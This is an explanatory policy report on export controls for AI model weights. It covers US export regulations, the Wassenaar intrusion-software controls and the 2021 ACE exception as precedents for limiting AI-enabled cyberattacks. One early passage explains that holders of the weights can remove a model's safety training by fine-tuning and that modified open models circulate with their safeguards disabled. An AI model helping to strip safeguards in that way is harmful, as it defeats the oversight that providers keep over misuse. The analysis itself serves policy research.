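# Export controls on frontier AI model weights as a limit on offensive cyber capability

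## What model weights are and how export controls work

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Export controls on them are legal limits on sending them to another country or, in some cases, to a foreign person inside the exporting country. Governments have long licensed the export of dual-use items such as machine tools and encryption software, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States extended this licensing to the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025 through the AI diffusion rule, then withdrew the rule four months later. The United States and China both returned to the subject in 2026, with cyberattacks among the main concerns.

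### The weight file

Running a language model means doing a very long series of multiplications and additions. The program that carries them out is fairly short, and much of it is public knowledge. The numbers the program multiplies by, called weights or parameters, separate a capable model from a useless one. There are billions or trillions of them, and training adjusts them gradually to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that weights determine "how the model generates outputs". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

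Most users never have a copy of a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a provider's computers, which send back answers. This is called API (application programming interface) access. The provider can see the requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and replace the model at any time. Someone who has the weight file can copy it, train the model further and run it on their own machines without a provider monitoring them.

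According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who install it. Publication is also irreversible, while a developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later. This account is somewhat more credible because one of the two organizations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models and is therefore describing drawbacks of its own practice.

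Retraining matters most for misuse. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but a holder of the weights can often undo this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples. That person can then share the modified copy with many others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes numerous open-weight models that users have fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards, and it rates the technical countermeasures as immature. Removing harmful material from the training data seems to be a more durable safeguard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to methods that encrypt the parameters so that only holders of a key can modify the model, but these are at an early stage.

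Having a model's weights is not enough to use them well. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the added risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. These requirements reduce the risk from lone criminals much more than the risk from foreign militaries and intelligence services, which are well resourced and are also the recipients that export controls traditionally aim to stop.

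### File size and training compute

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters fills about 2 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to four bits, a step called quantization, cuts the file to about 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The full file fits on a portable drive. It takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, and the quantized version takes a little over one hour.

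Running the model is harder than moving it, because the weights normally have to be in the memory of specialized chips. At 80 gigabytes per chip, holding the weights takes seven chips for the quantized model and 25 for the full version, not counting working memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use export controls, drafted its rule with the portability of model weights in mind. In the rule's text, as archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS warns companies that rent out computing power about helping certain foreign customers train covered models, because the resulting weights might cross a border without a license "due to their digital nature".

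File size is a poor guide to how much effort went into a model. For that, regulators have turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which specialists abbreviate as FLOP. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token the model reads, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or four, so training uses about six operations per parameter for each token.

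Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. The idle blocks take up storage but do almost no arithmetic, so for these models the formula should count only the active parameters.

Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any token, on 30 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is about one-eleventh of the AI diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26. If all trillion parameters were active, training on the same text would take 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold, but the weight file would be the same size. With 50 billion active parameters, the developer would need more than 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. These estimates are first approximations because they cover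 only training on the text and exclude later stages, such as reinforcement learning.

### How an export control operates

Three US departments control exports, according to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025). Treasury runs sanctions, State licenses weapons, and Commerce, through BIS, handles commercial items that could have military uses. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One purpose Congress listed in the act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, is to keep items out of activities meant to cause "significant interference with or disruption of critical infrastructure". Congress did not mention AI there, but the phrase describes a serious cyberattack fairly well.

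BIS exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may export without a license unless the regulations require one. BIS's *Part 732* lists five facts that determine whether they do: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

To check whether an item needs a license because of what it is and where it is going, an exporter first finds it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. The exporter then looks up the destination in the Country Chart. An X in the cell for that country and reason for control means the export needs a license. Exporters may classify their own products, but they are responsible for mistakes. Items that are subject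 to the regulations but not on the list are classified as EAR99, and for most destinations the item itself does not trigger a license requirement.

Whether an item needs a license also depends on who receives it and how it will be used. BIS forbids anyone to knowingly send any item within its jurisdiction, listed or unlisted, to a prohibited end user or for a prohibited end use without a license. Cremean stresses that this rule covers US-origin products that have no entry of their own on the control list. A weight file could therefore need a license for one customer but not for another in the same country. The last of the five facts, conduct, covers support such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

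An exporter who needs a license should first look for a license exception, which is a conditional standing permission. According to BIS, the exporter must apply for a license unless an exception covers every license requirement that applies to the shipment. The AI diffusion rule, for example, included an exception that let exporters send controlled weights, without individual licenses, to companies headquartered in a short list of countries. The recipient had to be outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, which include China, and had to store the weights in a facility that met specified security guidelines. Such exceptions generally do not lift the prohibitions on end users and end uses.

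US jurisdiction over an item also continues after the item leaves the country. BIS's *Part 734* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes an upload. Moving the item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Each can require its own license. The regulations also cover some foreign-made items, if these contain more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 25 percent by value, and 10 percent for a few destinations) or if their makers used certain US technology or equipment.

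Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents of the United States. It also does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, so whether it covers model weights depends on how regulators classify them. BIS numbered its entry for weights 4E091, and the E marks the technology part of the control list.

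The export rule for encrypted files suits model weights well. A company may send or store unclassified technology abroad without it legally counting as an export, provided that the company encrypts the file end to end to a stated standard and does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. But the company needs a license to share the key if it knows that doing so will release the technology to someone for whom a license would have been required. API access does not fit these legal terms well, because the weights stay where they are and only the model's answers cross the border.

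### The published exclusion and foreign availability

The EAR do not cover most published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to the public, placing it in a public library or handing it out at an open conference is enough.

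Weights that need an export license may therefore stop needing one once their developer posts them for download. The condition about further dissemination leaves some cases unclear, but a developer that gives weights only to approved applicants, or forbids recipients to pass them on, has probably not published them in this sense.

The exclusion's exceptions show that regulators can narrow it. Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets further conditions. Files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm also stay under control. BIS also reminds US persons that a separate prohibition on supporting weapons proliferation and certain foreign military-intelligence users applies even to items outside the regulations, including published ones.

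An export control can lose its purpose if a US developer publishes the item or if a comparable item is available from abroad. The second case is known in export law as foreign availability. BIS's *Part 768* sets four tests for it: the comparable item must come from a non-US source, the country in question must actually be able to get it, the quality must be comparable, and the quantity must be enough to make the US control ineffective. An exporter whose application BIS has refused can submit evidence of foreign availability, and the Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. After a positive finding, the Secretary removes the control or grants the license, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. A President who overrides the finding must pursue negotiations with the supplying governments to end the availability.

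This procedure is outdated and covers only items under national security controls. It rests on the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, and its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania alongside Russia and China. Almost any available foreign model would pass the quantity test, because one copy of its weights can supply a whole country. The result would therefore depend mostly on whether the model is of comparable quality, which has to be measured. The need to measure it became pressing when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026.

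The old act's underlying idea survives in the 2018 law, in which Congress found that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources "generally are less effective". Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider its development in other countries and the control's effect on its development at home, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. The remaining statutory factor, according to Cremean, is how well the control would limit the technology's spread abroad.

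### The argument for controlling weights

The simplest argument for weight controls is that a model's ability to find flaws in software and break into computers is stored in its weights. People without the weights can use the model only under a provider's supervision, if the provider lets them use it at all. A state that limits who receives the weights therefore limits who can use that ability unsupervised.

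The argument needs three premises, and it needs all of them to hold for long enough to matter:

1. Capability tracks the controlled measure. An entry on a control list has to pick out models by some property that an exporter can check, such as training compute. The models above the line must be the ones that add substantially to a cyberattack, and the models below it must not.

2. Weights do not leak. A license requirement binds a company that knows it is exporting. It does nothing directly about a thief, or an employee with a portable drive. The capability must also not escape by distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first and never handles the original file.

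3. No equivalent is available elsewhere. The recipient who is refused a license must be unable to download a comparable model, buy one from a third country or train one at home. A single exporting state cannot bring this about through its own licensing, and Congress wrote in the U.S. Code that multilateral export controls "are most effective".

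## 2013 to 2017: the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The closest precedent for a multilateral control on model weights is the Wassenaar Arrangement's control on hacking tools. In December 2013 the Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, added software and equipment for breaking into computers to its dual-use list. It then had 41 members, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union. The lists have no legal force of their own. As Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) explains, each member has to write the entries into national law and decides alone whether to license a particular export.

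### Why states acted in 2013

Pressure for the control came mainly from human rights campaigners. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, recounts that human rights organizations sued a French company for supplying equipment to the Libyan government. Privacy International, a British campaign group, pressed its government to restrict such sales under existing law.

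Britain and France each brought a proposal to Wassenaar. France's covered systems that sift the traffic on a national-scale network and map the relationships between people. Britain's covered what its drafters called "offensive cyber tools" and became the entry on intrusion software. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* identified FinFisher and Hacking Team as two companies whose products the British text seemed to describe. Both openly sold governments the means to take over a target's phone or computer. Hacking Team promised in its brochures to get past antivirus programs and firewalls, and FinFisher boasted of evading 40 antivirus systems.

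Wassenaar's remit is security, and it publicly justified controlling the new items on the grounds that they could, under certain conditions, be "detrimental to international and regional security and stability". The quotation is from the text of its statement as reproduced by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups.

### What the entries covered

The definition of intrusion software has two parts, and a program must meet both. It must be specially designed or modified either to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine. It must also do one of two things:

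- extract data from a device, or alter the data on it
- change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions supplied from outside

The definition leaves out debuggers, tools for reverse engineering, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track their own equipment.

Wassenaar's members listed items related to intrusion software, but not the software itself. According to slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement, they left it out because every instance of it is different and because any infected device could become a potential export violation. A traveler carrying an infected phone across a border might have needed a license. The original wording is in the list published by the Wassenaar Arrangement in March (2015), and the later wording is in its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022).

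| Entry | What it covered at first | What had changed by the end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems and equipment for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | "Command and control" replaced operation and communication |
| 4.D.4 | Software for the same functions | Same rewording, plus an exclusion for authorized software updates |
| 4.D.1.a | Software for developing or producing the items above | No exclusion added |
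| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using those items | Exclusions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself | The same two exclusions |

Access Now, a digital rights group, examined how this applied to FinFisher and Hacking Team. The program that ends up on the victim's phone does not need a license, but the product a police officer uses to create, install and direct that program does.

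Entry 4.E.1.c is an exception to this pattern because it covers know-how for writing software that the list does not otherwise control. The entry applies to "technology", which in export law means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser and writes a short program, known as an exploit, to prove that the flaw is dangerous. If the exploit gets around one of the browser's protections and makes the browser run outside instructions, it meets the definition of intrusion software. The researcher could send the exploit abroad without a license but might need one for the notes explaining how to build it. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) observes that the amendment implicitly covered vulnerabilities and exploits, which had previously been unregulated.

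The controls seem to have caught legitimate research tools by accident. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reported that officials involved in the drafting had never intended to cover such tools and had tried to keep them out. The group was still worried about the technology entry.

The list's general notes gave researchers some protection by exempting basic scientific research and anything "in the public domain". But security researchers normally keep a new flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, since publishing it earlier would help attackers. The public-domain exemption therefore did not cover the most responsible way of handling a flaw.

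### The US proposal of May 2015

BIS published its draft of the US rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), in the Federal Register on May 20, 2015. The draft proposed a license requirement for every destination except Canada, with almost no license exceptions apart from some for exports to or on behalf of the US government. It also removed the exemption for mass-market software, which would otherwise have covered many commercial security products.

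BIS would have looked favorably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to business partners in a group of mostly allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have judged other applications case by case, with human rights among the considerations. But it would have applied a presumption of denial to any item with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Applicants would have had to explain how their product excluded such functions or else declare them, and BIS could have demanded the relevant source code.

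BIS said the rule would affect defenders. It named penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weak points, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It acknowledged that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research. It expected to soften the loss of exceptions by issuing broad licenses to certain types of customers.

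The proposal drew 264 comments, and much of the criticism concerned bug reports. Martin and Willis (2015) wrote on Google's security blog that the company had paid more than $4 million in rewards to researchers around the world who reported flaws. In a passage that Threatpost quoted, they warned that Google would need thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of licenses, because the rule could cover its emails, code reviews and bug trackers. They called the rules "dangerously broad and vague", according to iTnews' *Google joins chorus against infosec export controls proposal*, and asked for a standing exemption for reporting flaws.

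Google had an interest in giving a high estimate, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Under the deemed export rule, explaining an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same US office could count as an export. A company with engineers of many nationalities would face this problem every working day.

Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the rule would directly affect research there and was still vague despite the agency's published answers to common questions. Hinck reports that the security companies Symantec and FireEye objected to the Wassenaar definition itself, because ordinary protective software also hooks into a system and modifies how its code runs. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) gave Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for trying out exploits, as an example of a shared testing tool that would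 have needed an export license on a broad reading. Its free, open-source edition would probably have been exempt as published software, but the commercial editions would not.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, blamed much of this on BIS's drafting rather than Wassenaar's text. EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain had implemented the same entries without affecting vulnerability reporting or fuzzing (feeding a program malformed inputs until it fails), and argued that BIS had disregarded the protections in Wassenaar's general notes. EFF seems right about the license exceptions and the mass-market exemption, which were BIS's own choices, but its argument does not answer the complaint about the definition, which every member had adopted.

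The opposition to the draft is more persuasive because it came from human rights and internet freedom groups as well as industry, and many of those groups wanted spyware controlled. Commerce withdrew the draft, and BIS did not issue a rule on these items until 2021.

### The renegotiation

In March 2016, after criticism from the House oversight committee, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed from the Wassenaar list. Changes need consensus, so US negotiators had to persuade all 40 other members, including Russia. They failed that December, even with technical experts from the security industry on the delegation. Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues record in *The export control regimes* that opposition from other members left room for only minor changes.

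One of these was probably the replacement of "operation" and "communication with" by "command and control". Hinck dates the change to 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) does not mention entry 4.A.5, where the new wording also appears. The change was useful to defenders because a program that analysts use to study captured malware may well communicate with it, even though the analysts are not directing an attack.

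In December 2017 the members went further and excluded software limited to delivering updates, if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorizes the update and the result is not itself intrusion software or a tool for running it. They also added a note exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology entries. The first covers sharing information about flaws, and the list describes the second as exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for fixing it. A further note preserved national authorities' right to check that exporters are complying.

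These exclusions depend on why someone is sending the information and to whom. A researcher can send an exploit write-up to the manufacturer to get the flaw fixed without a license, but may need one to sell the same document to a broker who supplies intelligence agencies. This was a sensible solution because attackers and defenders can use the same tools, as CyberScoop noted.

In The Hill, Katie Moussouris, a security researcher and technical expert on the US delegation, called the progress substantial and important. CyberScoop, citing Moussouris, reported that researchers doing disclosure and incident response would no longer have to worry about needing a license to sell or share their tools abroad. That goes somewhat beyond the text, because the two exclusions apply to technology but not to systems or software. A commercial penetration testing product could therefore still be controlled.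 Hinck also doubted that the changes settled complaints that the definition was too broad.

### Whether the controls reduced the spyware trade

When the EU adopted the entries, Human Rights Watch (2015) wrote that countries known for abusing human rights would no longer be able to buy surveillance technology legally from Europe, where it said most producers were based.

The later record is discouraging. When the EU finished rewriting its dual-use regulation in 2021, Amnesty International's *New EU Dual Use Regulation agreement ‘a missed opportunity’ to stop exports* (2021) said that European companies had kept exporting surveillance technology to places where the authorities targeted journalists and human rights defenders. Both it and a joint analysis by several campaign groups, published by Reporters Without Borders (2021), said that companies from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had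 sold facial recognition systems and network cameras to major participants in China's surveillance program, and that FinFisher software had been used against Turkey's main opposition party during a protest.

The Chinese sales provide little evidence about the 2013 entries, which do not cover cameras or facial recognition. The Turkish case is more relevant because FinFisher was one of the products the entries were supposed to catch. Even so, finding the software in use does not establish when it left Europe, from which country, or whether the exporter had a license. Such cases show that the controls did not end the trade, but they leave open whether the trade would have been larger without them. A firm answer would require sales figures from before and after 2015, along with counts of refused licenses.

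Defenders of the controls had promised less than Human Rights Watch did. As Guest explained on the science news site SciDev.Net, Wassenaar requires companies to obtain licenses and exporting states to report transfers to the other members, but it does not ban any exports. Governments learn who is selling what to whom and have a clear legal ground for refusing a sale. In 2017, members also improved their electronic system for sharing approvals and denials. In *International body moving to restrict export of surveillance systems*, Privacy International accepted that controls would not stop regimes from violating rights and argued only that they would make spying systems harder to sell. This more modest claim is plausible, but a legal ground for refusing a sale matters only if the government wants to refuse it.

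National differences weakened the controls further. The United States did not implement them for years. Israel, which is not a member but whose law automatically adopts the Wassenaar lists, tried in early 2016 to define intrusion software more rigorously. Within months it substantially cut back its license requirements, according to Hinck. Some states were also slow to adopt changes to the list. In 2013 South Africa's law still referred to the 2010 version, and the EU had not enacted Wassenaar's 2010 changes until April 2012.

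### From hacking tools to model weights

The drafters of the 2013 controls had an advantage over anyone drafting a control on model weights, because FinFisher and Hacking Team built their products to break into devices and advertised them for that purpose. Even so, according to Just Security, it was hard for governments to write rules that would cover FinFisher but not vulnerability information or automatic updaters.

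A general-purpose model is harder to define by its use. Entry 4.D.4 covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. A model that learned to write exploits while learning to program was not specially designed for that, however well it writes them. A version fine-tuned to write exploits might qualify, if regulators treated weights as software. A training compute threshold avoids arguments about purpose, but it also covers models used mostly for translation or medicine.

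Controls on weights would probably burden defenders less than controls on intrusion software. Security teams constantly exchange information about flaws, but few companies hold the weights of a frontier model, and those companies seldom need to send them abroad. Defenders in other countries could still use the model through an API, unless the government restricted that too. The controls would mainly hinder developers with foreign staff and those who need their own copy of the model, such as an organization that cannot let its source code leave its premises.

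However, the 2017 solution would not work well for weights. An exploit that a researcher reports to a manufacturer loses much of its value once users install the fix. If a developer sends a weight file to a foreign hospital for network defense, the file remains just as capable of attack, and anyone who copies it could use it for that purpose. An exclusion for defensive use would therefore depend on how securely the recipient stored the file.

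Differences between countries' export controls would also matter more for model weights than for spyware. Edin Omanovic of Privacy International warned in an interview reported by Techweez (2014) that some surveillance technologies are "intangible and very easy to export", which makes enforcement harder than for conventional arms. Weights share this property. But spyware customers usually depend on the seller for updates and new exploits, so a government can still hamper them by refusing a later license. Someone who holds a weight file needs nothing more from the developer, so one lenient or careless state could be enough to let a model spread.

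Wassenaar's public-domain exemption sets the same condition as the US published exclusion, and the list specifies that copyright restrictions do not disqualify an item. Most open-weight models would probably qualify. Unless the members rewrote the exemption, a Wassenaar entry for weights would cover only models whose developers had kept the weights private.

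## 2021 to 2022: US cybersecurity export rules and License Exception ACE

The United States adopted the Wassenaar entries on hacking tools in October 2021, almost eight years after its negotiators agreed to them. BIS largely kept the wording Wassenaar members agreed on in 2017. Its main addition was a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), under which the need for a license depends mostly on who the customer is.

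BIS justified the controls in its interim rule of October 21, *Information Security Controls* (2021), on the grounds that the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or disrupting networks. It planned for the rule to take effect in January 2022 but postponed it to March 7 while it prepared more guidance. The final text appeared in the Federal Register (2022) on May 26. The interim rule drew 12 comments, compared with 264 for the 2015 draft, which suggests that the security industry found the new rule much easier to accept.

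### What the entries cover

The US codes follow Wassenaar's numbering, so 4.A.5 became 4A005. Five entries concern intrusion software. 4A005 covers the systems and equipment that generate, deliver or direct it, and 4D004 covers software that does the same. 4D001.a covers software for developing those items, and 4E001.a and 4E001.c cover the related technology.

The rule also covers the national-scale traffic surveillance systems that France had proposed controlling under Wassenaar. These are listed under 5A001.j, and the related test equipment, software and technology are under 5B001.a, 5D001.a, 5D001.c and 5E001.a.

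BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that the entries do not cover exploits themselves, even secret ones, or information about the discovery of a flaw. BIS therefore said it would not ask companies to share the technical details of their zero-days. The entries also do not cover port scanners, packet sniffers, or scanners that find a vulnerability without exploiting it.

Many commercial penetration testing products encrypt their traffic or crack passwords. BIS left these products under 5D002, an older entry for encryption software with its own license exception. In May 2022, BIS added ACE's condition on unauthorized use to that exception so that sellers could not avoid the condition by adding encryption to a tool.

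### How the exception works

Without an exception, exporting an item under the intrusion software entries takes a license for every country except Canada. ACE removes that requirement for most customers. Under the current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, an exporter can work through it in five steps:

1. Start from permission. ACE covers exports, reexports, in-country transfers and deemed exports, and the exporter does not have to apply to BIS to use it.

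2. Rule out the embargoed destinations. ACE is unavailable for country groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and for deemed exports to their nationals.

3. Ask whether the customer is a government end user of a country in group D. This group has five parts: D:1 for national security concerns, D:2 to D:4 for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns, and D:5 for US arms embargoes. If the country is in any of them, ACE is generally unavailable for its government.

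4. If the customer is private, ask whether it is in a D:1 or D:5 country. ACE is then available only for favored end users, for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and for deemed exports.

5. Ask how the customer will use the item. ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use it against a computer system without permission from those responsible for the system.

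The definition of a government end user covers agencies at every level, state research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf. It also includes utilities and transport operators if a foreign government owns 25 percent or more of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. BIS added much of this detail in May 2022, after commenters called the original definition vague.

Favored end users are banks and other financial firms, insurers, civil health and medical institutions, and subsidiaries of US companies. They can receive the intrusion software items even in China, but not the network surveillance systems. The definition of a government end user excludes them, so a state-owned commercial bank in Shanghai would seem to qualify as a favored end user.

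The 2017 notes exclude technology shared for disclosure or incident response from the control entries, whoever receives it. The notes do not apply to software and equipment, so exporters of those have to rely on ACE. A company can therefore explain an attack to a group D government that is repairing its network, but usually needs a license to send it a controlled tool for the same job. ACE makes an exception for the national incident response teams of a few friendly group D states, which in 2021 included Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.

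Either carve-out applies only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or handling the incident. Commenters asked BIS to extend the carve-outs to routine sharing among researchers. BIS declined, replying in the Federal Register that many of the activities they described, such as discussing attackers' techniques, were not controlled.

The condition on unauthorized use applies in every country, including US allies. Use is unauthorized unless "the owner, operator, or administrator" of the system has agreed to it, and the text has no exemption for a court warrant. A US company that knows the German police will use its product to break into suspects' phones would therefore appear to need a license. Commenters asked what "reason to know" meant for surveillance products. BIS answered that its ordinary definition of knowledge applied and referred them to its general know-your-customer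 guidance.

### The same tool for three customers

Suppose a US company sells an unpublished penetration testing program that launches exploits and then directs the software they install on the target. The program has no encryption functions, so it falls under 4D004.

| Recipient | Result under ACE | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A bank in Germany | No license needed | The company has reason to know that the bank will attack someone else's network |
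| A police agency in a group D state | License needed, even for testing its own network | Little. In Israel or Taiwan the police could receive traces of certain break-ins as evidence, but not the tool |
| A private researcher in China | License needed for general research | The researcher is responsible for fixing a flaw and needs the tool to do it |

China is a D:5 country, according to BIS guidance on AI training, so the researcher has to fit one of the carve-outs. A researcher who works for the manufacturer of a flawed product and needs the tool to reproduce the flaw would probably qualify. According to BIS, a general wish to improve a customer's security skills would not be enough.

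ACE no longer covers the tool if the researcher also acts on behalf of a Chinese ministry, because the researcher is then a government end user. BIS gives the example of a US specialist who trains a corporate partner's security staff in a D:1 country. The specialist can share controlled tools with the staff under ACE, but needs a license if local officials and their technical consultants attend.

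If the same researcher took a job at the company's US office, ACE would let colleagues share the controlled source code and technology, provided the researcher was not acting for a government. This resolves much of Google's 2015 complaint about engineers of many nationalities working in one office, although nationals of embargoed countries would still need licenses.

### Whether the entries cover AI models and agents

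Both 4A005 and 4D004 depend on whether a product was "specially designed" or modified for a controlled purpose. This test concerns what the developer built the product to do, so a product that merely happens to be useful to an attacker is much harder to fit under it. BIS applied the test to tools for jailbreaking phones, which remove the manufacturer's restrictions. A commercial product specially designed to deliver jailbreaking exploits could fall under 4D004.

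A general AI model probably falls outside these rules for this reason. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for cybersecurity, yet it had advanced offensive abilities.

It is also doubtful that weights count as "software", since they are numbers that a program uses. The technology entry, 4E001.c, does not need a specially designed product, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the EAR define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use something. People wrote exploits long before language models existed, so it would be hard to argue that a general model's weights are required to write them.

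The entries may cover a model's answers more easily than the model itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the definition of technology arguably covers outputs that help someone develop or use controlled cyberattack tools. A detailed explanation of how to build an exploit could then fall under 4E001.c, although the finished exploit would not. If so, a provider would have to apply the steps of ACE to individual users and answers.

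When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on other powers. That choice is only weak evidence of how officials read the 2021 entries, because ACE would have allowed most of the access the department wanted to stop even if the models had fallen under 4D004.

A purpose-built hacking agent is more likely to fall under 4D004. It combines a model with a scaffold, the program that lets the model run tools and act on the results. A scaffold designed to deliver exploits and direct compromised machines fits the description in 4D004. An agent designed to write its own exploits would also fit the word "generation" in that entry. But an agent that only finds and reports flaws is closer to the vulnerability scanners that BIS excludes.

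Classifying an agent could still be difficult. Happe and colleagues write that an expert can list the possible actions of a traditional tool, but that an agent's actions are not predictable. Because an exporter cannot test everything an agent might do, classification would probably depend more on the developer's design documents and marketing than it does for an ordinary tool.

The entries would also be fairly easy to avoid. A scaffold that its developer has published is outside the EAR, so a buyer could combine it with a general model that the entries do not cover. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that offensive capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the evaluation protocol together. If that is right, two parts that are each uncontrolled could form a system that would need a license if a company sold it as one product.

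A company could also avoid the entries by keeping its agent on a US server and letting foreign customers direct it over the internet. BIS told penetration testers in 2022 that running their software from a US server for an overseas client is not an export, and the same reasoning would apply to an agent. The entries would mainly affect an unpublished, purpose-built agent that the customer installs on its own machines.

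### Control by end user and control by item

A control based only on the item is simpler to apply, because the exporter can classify the product once. BIS proposed something close to this in 2015, which would have burdened defenders almost everywhere, whereas ACE spares most of them. In the interim rule, BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for the exception and about 50 would need a license application. Another 120 shipments under existing entries brought the estimate to 170 applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520.

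The cost figure is too low to be a realistic measure of the burden. BIS extrapolated part of it from general trade statistics and counted only the half hour or so that each application form takes, not the harder work of deciding whether ACE applies. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, and BIS replied that nobody had offered a better one.

The law firm DLA Piper made a related criticism in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), describing ACE as "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of transactions. The first point is correct, as the Chinese researcher's case illustrates. The second seems overstated, since the default permission covers private customers in most countries.

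The main drawback of this approach is the need to check identities. One company warned BIS that checking people's government ties would discourage cooperation with foreign researchers who report flaws. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement so that group D governments could not obtain tools through people acting for them.

That aim is reasonable, but the protection is uneven. A front company in China needs a license unless it can pass as a favored end user or claim to be fixing a flaw. In a country that is only in D:2, D:3 or D:4, private customers need no license by default, so a front company there could buy the tool if the seller had no reason to suspect who was behind it.

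Exporters can check a customer's identity more easily than its intent. The condition on unauthorized use depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know at the time of export, so an export does not breach it if the customer conceals a plan to misuse the tool or forms one later.

These checks are manageable for a company that sells penetration testing software to a limited number of organizations, but they would be much harder for an API provider with millions of users. Happe and colleagues note that AI agents have sharply lowered the skill needed to use offensive tools, which widens the range of people a provider would have to consider. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users even by nationality in June 2026. Under ACE, a provider would also need to know their employers and purposes.

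Transfers of closed-weight models are closer to the sales ACE was written for, because a developer would send the file to few recipients and could investigate each one. A similar license exception could therefore work for weights if the exporter also vetted the recipient's security.

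## January 2025: the AI diffusion rule's control on model weights

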